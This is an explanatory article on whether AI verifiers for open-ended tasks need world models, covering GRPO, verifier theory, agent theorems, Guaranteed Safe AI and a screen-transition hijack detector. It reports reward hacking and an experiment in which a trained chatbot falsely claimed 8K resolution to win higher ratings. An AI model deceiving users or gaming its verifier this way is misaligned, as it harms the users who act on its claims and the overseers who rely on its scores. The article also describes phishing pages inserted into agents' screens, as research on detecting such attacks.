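# Whether checking open-ended AI outputs requires a world model, and how generators and verifiers can be trained together

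## Generators, verifiers and world models

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers use it to improve large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. The method requires a score for every attempt, and some requests are much easier to score than others.

A shop owner might ask a language model what 14 boxes of candles cost at £23 a box with 10% off. The answer is £289.80, and a short program can compare the model's reply with that figure. The same owner might instead ask how to bring more customers into the shop this winter. Many replies would be reasonable, so there is no answer key, and the owner will not know for months whether the advice was good.

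A sum is a checkable task because a rule, a reference answer or a test can mark any output right or wrong. Giving advice is an open-ended task. In both cases, the model that writes the reply is the generator (research papers often call it the policy). The verifier scores the reply, and can be a rule, a program, a person or another trained model. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks. Extending it to open-ended tasks depends on what a verifier needs in order to judge them. One proposed answer is a world model, which predicts what would follow from an action or a plan.

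### The training loop

In each round of training on the candle question, the generator produces several replies, which differ because the software picks each word partly at random. The verifier scores every reply. An algorithm then adjusts the generator's parameters to make higher-scoring replies more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

One widely used algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each reply only with the other replies to the same question. The result is the reply's advantage:

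advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the generator answers the candle question four times and only the first reply gives £289.80. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.433. The correct reply gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong reply gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct reply somewhat more likely, including those in any clumsy step on the way to the right answer, and every token in the wrong replies somewhat less likely. If all four replies are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the update.

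Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the generator nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. One correct reply among sixteen gets an advantage of about +3.87, more than twice the figure for one among four. To restrain updates, the full GRPO objective also uses clipping, which limits how much an update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from a reference copy. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, typically about as large as the generator, to estimate how well a reply ought to score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

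*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much a model can improve through a loop of generating and checking answers. At each training step, DeepSeek sampled 16 replies to each of 32 questions from its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero and rewarded only correct results and a required layout. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, even though DeepSeek had not first trained the model to imitate worked solutions.

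The formula works the same way wherever the rewards come from. If four pieces of winter advice score 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of 10, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the best gets an advantage of +1.41, the middle two get zero and the worst gets −1.41. If the verifier gave the 8 to a confident plan that would ruin the shop, training would push the generator towards that plan just as strongly.

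### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in how they reach a score and in their ground truth, the source of correctness that stands behind the score.

| Verifier | How it scores an output | Where its ground truth comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Compares the final answer with a reference answer | Whoever supplied the reference answer |
| Test suite | Runs the generator's code on prepared cases | Whoever wrote the tests |
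| Reward model | A trained network outputs a number | Preferences between outputs, usually people's |
| Language model as judge | A language model returns a verdict or a grade | The judge's own training, plus a reference answer if it has one |
| Rubric | A judge marks the output against written criteria, and a formula combines the marks | Whoever wrote the criteria, and the judge |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on checkable tasks, using an automatic mark as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term for a method that kept the existing recipe for learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where this works as mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. A fixed rule removes the errors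 of a learned reward model, but outputs can still pass the check without being correct, as when code exploits a gap in the tests. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the verifier's score without doing the task better.

A language model can also act as judge on checkable tasks. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a judge that receives the question, the reference answer and the generator's answer, and replies yes or no. Because it sees the reference answer, the judge only has to recognise that, for example, "Beethoven" and "Ludwig van Beethoven" are the same person, rather than know for itself who wrote a given symphony.

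DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, which rules could not judge. For the helpfulness reward model, the preferences came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of replies four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

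Rubrics break the judgement into smaller ones. For the winter advice, a rubric might ask whether the plan fits the owner's budget and whether it names a first step. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how large the judge has to be. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, a generator's rubric score on a science dataset rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, it rose only to 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. These scores measure how well the generator learned to meet the criteria, not whether the criteria captured what matters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) similarly says that rubrics extend beyond checkable domains but depend strongly on the verifier's quality.

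Developers also combine verifiers. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the generator is itself a world model that predicts what a computer environment will return after an action. A judge grades each prediction on five dimensions, and a program marks some of the predictions right or wrong. The judge's grades count nine times as much as the program's marks, but the program's stricter check helps guard against reward hacking.

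### Why checking is often easier than producing

A sudoku takes a long time to solve and very little time to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), built a general claim on such cases. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to produce them, in direct proportion. Verifiability in this sense has five conditions:

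- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The candle sum meets the first four, and Wei notes that averaging many right-or-wrong marks can substitute for the fifth. The winter advice fails most of the list. Its results take a season, and with one shop and one winter, the owner cannot try sixteen plans side by side. Sales also depend on the weather and on what the competitor across the road does, so even the real outcome is a noisy score. People would agree only partly, at best, on which plans are good, because an owner who wants free Sundays and an owner who wants profit would judge the same plan differently. The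 advice does better on ranking, since people can often pick the better of two plans even when they could not grade either one.

Poems are quick to read, and a judge model can process thousands, but they are hard to verify because readers disagree about what makes a poem good. In *What is RLVR?*, the preface to an online textbook, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" and gives this as the reason for dictating the early chapters instead of having a model draft them.

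When a task's outcome takes a long time to appear, a reward model or a judge makes checking fast and scalable by scoring the text immediately. But the score is an estimate of the outcome, and any error in the estimate adds noise.

Checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Wei's examples include adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes as much work as solving, and a novel diet, which takes a sentence to propose but would take years to test. Writing an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand makes every later check quick. The law is a rule of thumb. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But Wei also observes that benchmarks that fail those conditions struggle to become popular, so this evidence includes few tasks on which the law could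 have failed.

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at judging outputs than at producing them. It is a property of models, whereas Wei's asymmetry is a property of tasks. In the simple version used in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the gap is positive if choosing from several candidate answers yields the correct one more often than a single attempt does. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the average quality of a generator's outputs after they are filtered or reweighted using a verifier's scores, minus the average quality before.

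Their measurements show that a task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check. On 4-by-4 sudokus, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the answers that the same model rated highly raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Three smaller models of the same family gained almost nothing. On trivia questions the gain stayed below one point at every size, presumably because a model that lacks a fact can neither state it nor confirm it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could recall it. With more training, the gap between confirming and recalling usually closed.

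Two further results from Song and colleagues matter for co-training, which means training a generator and its verifier in the same process. With a fixed verifier, the gap was smaller for stronger generators, whose errors are harder to detect. The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when models trained on their own filtered answers. Both results support using a verifier that improves along with the generator and draws on some external ground truth.

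All these experiments used tasks with answer keys. Davidson and colleagues put matters of taste in a separate, "aesthetic" class of gap because the outputs are hard to measure objectively. So for a poem or the winter advice, nobody can be as confident about how large the gap is, or even that it is positive.

### What counts as a world model

With the winter advice, the owner would most like to know what would happen if the shop followed it. That is the kind of question a world model answers. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, give the usual modern form:

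s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

The model takes the current state of the world s and an action a, and assigns probabilities to the next state s′. For the shop, the state s might cover stock, prices and regular customers, the action a might be opening on Sundays, and s′ would be the same quantities a week later.

A model that does this for one step is a predictor. A simulator chains the steps together, so a user can run a whole plan forward and compare it with another. Chaining is hard because errors accumulate. If each weekly forecast were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve forecasts in a twelve-week run would be right only about 54% of the time. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets three tests for a simulator. Its forecasts must stay usable over many steps, a change of plan must change the forecast in a sensible direction, and no forecast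 may break the rules of the domain (for example, the shop cannot sell more candles than it has). The survey covers social and digital worlds as well as physical ones, which matters for advice because most of its consequences depend on other people.

Predictors and simulators are explicit world models because someone can query them separately. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) contrasts them with implicit ones, which encode regularities about the world without a separate part that predicts the next state. A language model, for example, learns from text full of events and their consequences, so it may give a low mark to a plan to halve every price without producing a sales forecast that the owner could inspect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) cites evidence that a language model trained on sequences of Othello moves formed an internal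 representation of the game, but warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long periods. Developers can also turn a language model into an explicit simulator by training it to write out the next state.

Researchers disagree over which systems count as world models. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, Angjoo Kanazawa of the University of California, Berkeley, says that a language model "already has a very good world model", though nobody really understands how it works. The same article reports that Yann LeCun left Meta to found a company that would build systems that understand the physical world. Video generators are also disputed. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and would separate models that predict the results of actions from those that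 only generate realistic footage.

The claim that a verifier needs a world model means different things under different definitions of "world model". Zhu accepts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Almost any competent judge of business advice has such a representation, which makes the claim close to trivially true. Chu and colleagues reserve the term for models that can be used to work out what an intervention would change. Under their definition, the claim would be false if a judge could reliably pick the better of two plans without being able to forecast the results of either.

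## The argument that checking open-ended work needs a world model

An accurate score for the winter advice would have to reflect next season's sales, yet the verifier gives its score before the season begins. The argument for putting a world model in the verifier starts from that difficulty and has four steps:

1. The worth of an open-ended output depends on what is true, or on what would happen if someone used the output.
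2. The verifier has to score the output before anyone sees the consequences.
3. So, luck aside, a score can be accurate only if it reflects a prediction of those consequences.
4. Whatever supplies the prediction is a world model.

A formula captures the first three steps:

V(x, y) = E[U(outcome) | x, y]

Here x is the request, y is the output and U assigns a value to each possible outcome. The ideal score V is the average of those values, weighted by how likely each outcome is given x and y. A verifier can therefore misjudge either U, which represents what the owner wants (such as profit or free Sundays), or the probabilities, which represent how customers and competitors behave. A world model helps only with the probabilities.

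Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make nearly the same argument about human raters. They say the usefulness of a chatbot's reply depends on what happens after the user acts on it, so a person who rates the reply straight after the conversation is rating a forecast. They add that the reply can influence this forecast, so a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic.

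Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated marketplace, where a customer played by a large language model chose among three products and only the chatbot could see the full list of features. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. When they trained a smaller model as the chatbot, using ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed 8K resolution for televisions that did not have it. When the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and true utility both rose.

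The outcomes in this marketplace were easy to simulate because a table already recorded whether each television had the feature, but nobody has such a table for next winter's sales. The experiment does add the condition that a verifier's forecast has to be independent of the output's own claims, which is why the method allows the developer to leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

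### The price cut

Suppose a generator writes a report advising the shop to cut the price of a candle from £10 to £9. Each candle costs the shop £6, and it sells 100 a week, so the weekly profit is 100 × £4 = £400. After the cut, the shop would make only £3 on each candle, so it would need to sell at least 134 a week to increase its profit (134 × £3 = £402).

Confirming every line of that arithmetic doesn't help a verifier judge whether the advice is good. That depends on whether a 10% price cut will increase sales by a third, which is a fact about the customers.

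Suppose two shops receive the same report. One has rivals on the same street selling similar candles at £9.50, and the cut would lift its sales to 150 and its profit to £450. The other is the only gift shop in a village, where sales would reach 110 and profit would drop to £330. If a verifier gives the report the same score for both shops, the score is wrong for at least one of them. To be right for both, the score has to depend on whatever makes demand differ between them.

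The verifier only needs to know whether sales would be above or below 133, not the whole demand curve, which gives sales at every possible price. A crude rule might be enough, such as "a small discount rarely raises a gift shop's sales by a third".

Uncertainty makes the task slightly harder. Suppose there is a 60% chance that sales rise to 140 and a 40% chance that they stay at 100. The cut will probably raise profit, but the average profit is 0.6 × £420 + 0.4 × £300 = £372, which is worse than leaving the price alone. The verifier still makes a single comparison, but it now has to compare average sales (124 here) with the threshold, rather than judge whether sales are more likely to fall above or below it.

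The fourth step of the argument conflates two claims. The strong claim is that a verifier needs an explicit simulator, which someone could run on a plan to get a forecast. The weak claim is that it needs predictive knowledge in some form, perhaps only a tendency to give low marks to the kinds of plan that fail. The example of the two shops supports the weak claim but not the strong one, because the crude rule about discounts could score both reports correctly if it also took account of nearby rivals, without ever producing a sales forecast.

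An explicit model may still be worth having, because the owner could compare its forecast with actual sales and reuse it to evaluate a price of £8. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) covers verifiers that check agents' actions with explicit or implicit models, including one that uses an implicit model to rank candidates without simulating any steps.

Explicit world models bring their own risk, which *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes for scientific research. It proposes Zetema, a system in which a world model predicts an experiment's observations, costs and risks before anyone runs it. The model's errors then affect which ideas get resources. An over-cautious model would suppress unusual ideas that would have worked, and an overconfident one would keep choosing ideas that look promising only because of its errors. Zetema therefore tracks the model's uncertainty and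 can respond to high uncertainty with a small pilot instead of rejecting the idea.

### Ways round the argument

The argument does not apply to some outputs, because their worth does not depend on the future. Later events cannot make a valid proof invalid, so a program can check it line by line using the rules of inference, without predicting anything. A program can also check the price report's claim that 134 sales at £3 come to more than 100 sales at £4. But rules can establish only what follows from the assumptions, and the report's recommendation depends on an assumption about demand. Reports also make claims about the present, such as that the shop across the road charges £9.50, and checking these takes a visit or a record rather than a forecast.

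The owner could also avoid predicting by trying the cut for a week and counting sales. This removes the second step of the argument, because the score now comes after the consequences. But a trial takes time, and its result is noisy. If customers arrive independently of one another, a shop that averages 133 sales a week will often be 11 or 12 above or below that figure, so a trial week with 140 sales would be very weak evidence that the cut had worked. Customers might also stock up during the trial and buy less afterwards. The owner would still have to predict whether a good week meant a good winter, though that is easier than the original prediction. Testing software has the same limitation, since running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tried. *RLAC* (2025) points out that testing complex code thoroughly would mean covering countless edge cases.

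A verifier that compares a report with expert work relies on the experts' predictions instead of making its own. If several experienced shopkeepers have advised similar shops against price cuts, the verifier can mark the report down for disagreeing with them without predicting demand itself, because their advice already reflects their experience of customers. A critic that learns from expert examples relies on the experts' knowledge in the same way. That knowledge is not enough when the shop differs from the ones the experts had in mind, or when the generator's plan is better than theirs.

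Other checks can reject an output but can't establish that it is good. If the report forecasts sales of 120, arithmetic is enough to reject it, because 120 × £3 is only £360. A plan to sell more candles than the shop can obtain also fails. Neither check uses any knowledge of customers, and a report that passes both could still ruin the shop. A generator trained against such checks alone is rewarded only for avoiding detectable faults, so it might stop stating its sales forecast.

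Whether judging a poem requires prediction depends on whose taste counts. Someone choosing a poem for their own wall can read it and see whether they like it. Their own reaction is what matters, and it happens during the check, so they don't need to predict it. But if a language model scores poems on behalf of other readers, and a poem's worth lies in how those readers respond, the model has to predict their responses. It then needs a model of readers in the same sense that checking the price report requires a model of shoppers. If the request was only for fourteen lines that rhyme, the verifier can do most of the check by applying rules.

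The weak claim still holds after these cases, but only for outputs whose worth depends on consequences that nobody has yet observed and nobody else has already predicted. Much business advice and many research proposals are like this. None of the cases supports the strong claim.

### A theorem about agents

A related question is whether an agent that can achieve many goals must contain a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it need not, because the world is its own best model and an agent can simply react to it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent must contain one.

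Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent must have at least two actions, every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states must stay fixed. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then take this action and land in that one", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

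Anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can then work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a true probability of 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore encode a more accurate model.

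In the proof, an investigator recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose that putting up a window display turns a normal week into a busy one with probability 0.3. The investigator tells the agent to try the display ten times, returning to a normal week before each attempt, and to aim for either at most r busy weeks or more than r. The agent has to signal its choice with its first action. The better choice is "more than 2" when r is 2, with a 62% chance of success, and "at most 3" when r is 3, with a 65% chance. So the best possible agent switches its choice between r = 2 and r = 3, and it would switch there only if the true probability lay between about 0.26 and 0.36. A hundred attempts would narrow the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

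The investigator never looks inside the agent or asks it for a forecast. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state yields the whole transition model. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the bound includes the failure rate.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues consider an agent whose only goals concern the state immediately after its first action, and prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred even from perfect behaviour on such goals. Such an agent needs only to pick the action most likely to produce the result it wants, so it would make the same choice between two actions whether their probabilities of success were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

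Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but not that the agent consults the model to plan. It therefore supports something like the weak claim and gives no evidence for or against the strong one.

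*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they observe only partly. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough for the result to hold.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its action from the current state alone will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its behaviour encodes an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, even if it is badly wrong elsewhere. Many web tasks, for example, depend on a single step such as logging in. Similarly,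 a verifier can score the price report correctly if it is right about demand at £9, even if it is wrong about most of the shop's business. However, the certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm an agent's knowledge of a transition only where someone already knows that probability.

### From agents to verifiers

All three papers are about agents that act, and none proves a version of the theorem for verifiers. Applying the theorem to a verifier is therefore an inference, and there are reasons both to accept and to doubt it.

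A verifier that picks the better of two plans is much like the short-sighted agent, because it makes one choice and needs only a correct ranking. There is also formal evidence that judging answers can require less than producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses reward models that compute their scores from a language model's own probabilities. Such a reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one even when the language model is only a constant factor more likely to write a correct answer than it was initially. If that likelihood started at one in a million and rose tenfold, the model could rank answers correctly but would almost never write a correct one. The result is not stated in terms of world models, but it is a reason not to assume that a capable verifier must contain everything a capable agent must.

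On the other hand, a verifier that gives accurate numbers for many different outputs reveals a lot. In the shop, the expected profit at any price is the margin multiplied by the expected sales. If an accurate verifier scores the £9 plan at £420, dividing by the £3 margin gives expected sales of 140. If it scores an £8 plan at £380, dividing by the £2 margin gives 190. Its scores for every price would give the whole demand curve, even if no part of the verifier looked like a simulator.

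The more varied the outputs a verifier has to score accurately, the more it needs to know. Checking one report takes one comparison with 133. Reinforcement learning may present the verifier with thousands of plans with different prices, opening hours and products, and a verifier that scored them all accurately would contain something close to a model of the shop's customers. This follows from the arithmetic when the scores are accurate expected profits, but the arithmetic implies much less about a verifier that only ranks plans, or one that is right most of the time.

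### Good test results from incoherent models

The theorems describe what a highly competent system must contain, but experiments have shown that a trained model can pass ordinary tests without being that competent.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate the problem using a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, nearly always makes a legal move, because a column is rarely full. With columns 1,000 discs high, the program can pass a test of legal moves on more than 99% of positions.

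To test a realistic case, they trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, covering 4,580 intersections. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. A model trained only on shortest routes also found the true shortest path between new pairs of points in 97% of cases, so by the usual standards it had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models treated different routes to the same intersection as leading to the same place. If the destination is also the same, exactly the same continuations should be possible after either route. On this test, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and a model trained on random wanderings through the city scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the street map implied by that second model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers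 that do not exist.

The flaws mattered once a journey left the expected route. The researchers replaced some of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The model trained on random wanderings coped far better, completing about half its journeys even when the chance was 75%. So an imperfect map can be good enough for some purposes, and varied training data helped produce one that held up better after detours.

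Large language models showed a similar pattern on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on the test of whether it allows the same further clues after two sets of clues that leave the same seating plans open. GPT-4 is an old model, so its score is a poor guide to current systems, but the gap between solving a task and representing it coherently does not depend on the model's age.

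In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later examined how a model applies what it has learned to a new task. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict orbits in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the gravitational force on each planet. The model's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different samples of solar systems, even though a model that had learned Newton's laws should have needed few examples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned shortcuts, each suited to a particular task. They also found that models that did better on their test did better on new tasks that depended on the underlying world.

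These findings are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes competence at a wide range of goals. The detours showed that the shortest-route taxi model lacked that competence. The findings also do not refute the weak claim, because a patchwork of shortcuts is still a kind of predictive knowledge. However, they show that a good test result guarantees little about that knowledge.

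None of these models was a verifier, but the lesson also applies to verifiers. Developers often test a verifier on typical outputs, much as the legal-turn test used typical journeys. Training then pushes the generator towards whatever scores highly, including outputs unlike any in the test, which are the verifier's equivalent of detours. A verifier that judges ordinary price cuts well might give a high mark to an odd scheme of vouchers and refunds because the verifier's training included nothing like it.

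### Guaranteed Safe AI

Because a model's hidden knowledge may be incoherent, one option is to build a separate world model that people can inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for systems whose failures could be dangerous. In its design, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee is more than reinforcement learning requires of a verifier, which only has to supply a score.

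They give the same reason for including a world model as the argument above. Without one, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for example that a reply contains no insults. To check that nobody who follows the reply comes to harm, the verifier needs a description of what happens next. They say that checking that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, one of their examples, would require a very detailed world model, because the harm can depend on many different facts in complicated ways.

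The proposal allows for several grades of world model. The lowest is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret. Causal models that people can test or that experts have fully audited rank above it, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can mix grades, using rigorous models of its sensors and looser ones of the people it deals with. The model may also be wrong some of the time. If the chance of an error is at most 1% in each week of a twelve-week plan, a plan that is safe according to the model has at least a 0.99¹² (about 89%) chance of being safe in reality.

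Critics doubt that anyone could build a good enough model. In a LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter argued that the world model would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it was checking. For instance, it would have to distinguish safe code from code with a hidden security hole. The commenter added that restricting the model to variables that matter for safety would not help much, because almost anything in the world can affect them.

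A defender of the proposal replied that many useful properties can be proved with little modelling. Engineers can prove that a cryptographic protocol is secure, given certain assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. They can also prove that a program will finish within a fixed time without modelling every input, or that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The critic answered that conventional tools already handle such cases, and asked for an important case where those tools fail but a purpose-built world model would work. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a new drug was toxic and would not need to cover anything else.

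The defender's examples are evidence against any claim that verification always requires a rich world model. They are weaker evidence about open-ended advice, because how much the model must cover depends on the property being checked. A list of prices is enough to check that a plan for the shop stays within a £500 budget, but checking that the plan will raise profits requires a model of the customers.

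Customers are the hardest part to model in the way a guarantee requires. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, names two main critiques, by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, both about the limits of formal verification. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that includes everything people might really do, even if it also includes things they would not. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them.

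For the price cut, that method gives no answer unless the set is narrow. If weekly sales after the cut could range from 110 to 150, weekly profit could range from £330 to £450. Part of that range is below the present £400, so no proof can show that the cut will raise profit. A verifier used for training can still give a useful score, because it needs only an estimate of average sales. With an estimate of 124, it would mark the report down, and it would be right more often than chance if its estimates even roughly matched customers' behaviour.

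## World models that check an agent's actions

AI agents that operate a phone or computer are a good test of whether a world model improves a verifier, because every tap produces a new screen that shows within seconds what the action did. The shop owner, by contrast, would wait weeks to find out whether a sales forecast was right. The world model can help before an action, when a judge uses its predictions to choose between candidate actions, or after it, when a program compares the predicted screen with the one that appeared.

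### Comparing the expected screen with the real one

A password page is normal after an agent taps "Sign in" in a shopping app, but if exactly the same page appears after the agent taps "View order", someone may be trying to steal the password. A verifier that checks only the page cannot distinguish the two cases. In *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a world model, LGWM, that can distinguish them.

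LGWM never draws the screen it expects. An encoder, which is a network that turns an image into numbers, divides the current screenshot into 512 patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers. A second encoder represents the action, including its type, any text and the position of a tap. A predictor network combines the two and outputs the 512 descriptions it expects for the next screen. Once the agent has acted, the first encoder processes the real new screen, and a program computes the gap between expectation and result:

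gap = 1 − cos(predicted screen, observed screen)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated, so a large gap marks the transition as suspicious. The whole check takes 17 milliseconds.

The training data were 1.85 million recorded transitions, each consisting of a screenshot, an action and the screenshot that followed. More than half came from one collection of Android recordings, and the rest from other mobile and web datasets. None had attack labels. Most taps change only a small part of the screen, so a model could get most patches right by copying the previous screenshot. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues gave changed patches eight times the weight of unchanged ones. They also trained part of the network to infer the action between two screens, so that the encoder would keep the details that distinguish one action's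 result from another's.

The test of LGWM used 222 pages that prompt for passwords or similar details. Each page appeared twice, once after the action that had really led to it (a legitimate transition) and once after an unrelated action, as if an attacker had inserted it (a hijacked transition). Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked transition is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Because the two copies of each page are identical, a verifier given only the page has an expected AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

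| Verifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Any check of the final page alone | 0.500 |
| Classifier that sees both screens and the action, but no prediction | 0.833 |
| Code2World, which writes out the expected screen as code for a judge to compare | 0.870 |
| gWorld-8B, which also produces an expected screen for a judge to compare | 0.885 |
| People (on 40 of the examples) | 0.958 |
| LGWM | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, asked whether the result fits the action | 0.988 |
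| Gemini 3.7 Flash, asked the same question | 0.995 |

LGWM gave the hijacked copy the larger gap in 219 of the 222 pairs. Its prediction clearly helped, since the classifier without one did much worse. But the best general-purpose models did equally well with no separate world model, which counts against the strong claim that a verifier needs an explicit simulator. These models must still encode in some form that "View order" should not lead to a password page, which fits the weak claim that a verifier needs predictive knowledge. LGWM's advantage is that it is small and fast enough to check every step an agent takes.

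The two systems that predicted the full screen used Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare their prediction with the real one. Gemini scored about 0.11 higher when it judged the transition without their predictions. A judge that already knows what to expect can evidently do worse when it has to rely on a weaker model's prediction. The two systems were also slow, taking at least 93 seconds per transition before Gemini began judging.

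Zhang and colleagues tested whether LGWM was really predicting the next screen. Its output had an average cosine similarity of 0.618 to the true next screen and only 0.245 to the current one, so it was not copying the current screen. To test for memorisation, they used the model to rank about 100 candidate screens. It ranked the true next screen first 68.3% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a baseline that reused the result of the most similar transition in the training data. The prediction also depended on the action. When the researchers changed the tap target in the model's input, the original prediction was closer to the true next screen than the new one 80% of the time.

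A similarity of 0.618 is well short of 1, but rough predictions were good enough here because the inserted pages came from unrelated recordings and so looked nothing like the expected ones. An attacker could instead design a page to resemble the expected one. Zhang and colleagues think this would be harder than imitating a legitimate page, but they have not measured how hard.

A large gap between the predicted and observed screens also doesn't mean that anything bad has happened. A push notification, for example, is unexpected but harmless. The size of the gap barely distinguished hijacked transitions from harmless surprises, with an AUC of 0.513. The researchers then used labelled examples to train a simple classifier on the direction of the difference, and it reached 0.953. The world model only predicted the expected screen, so the classifier had to learn from the labels which differences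 indicated harm.

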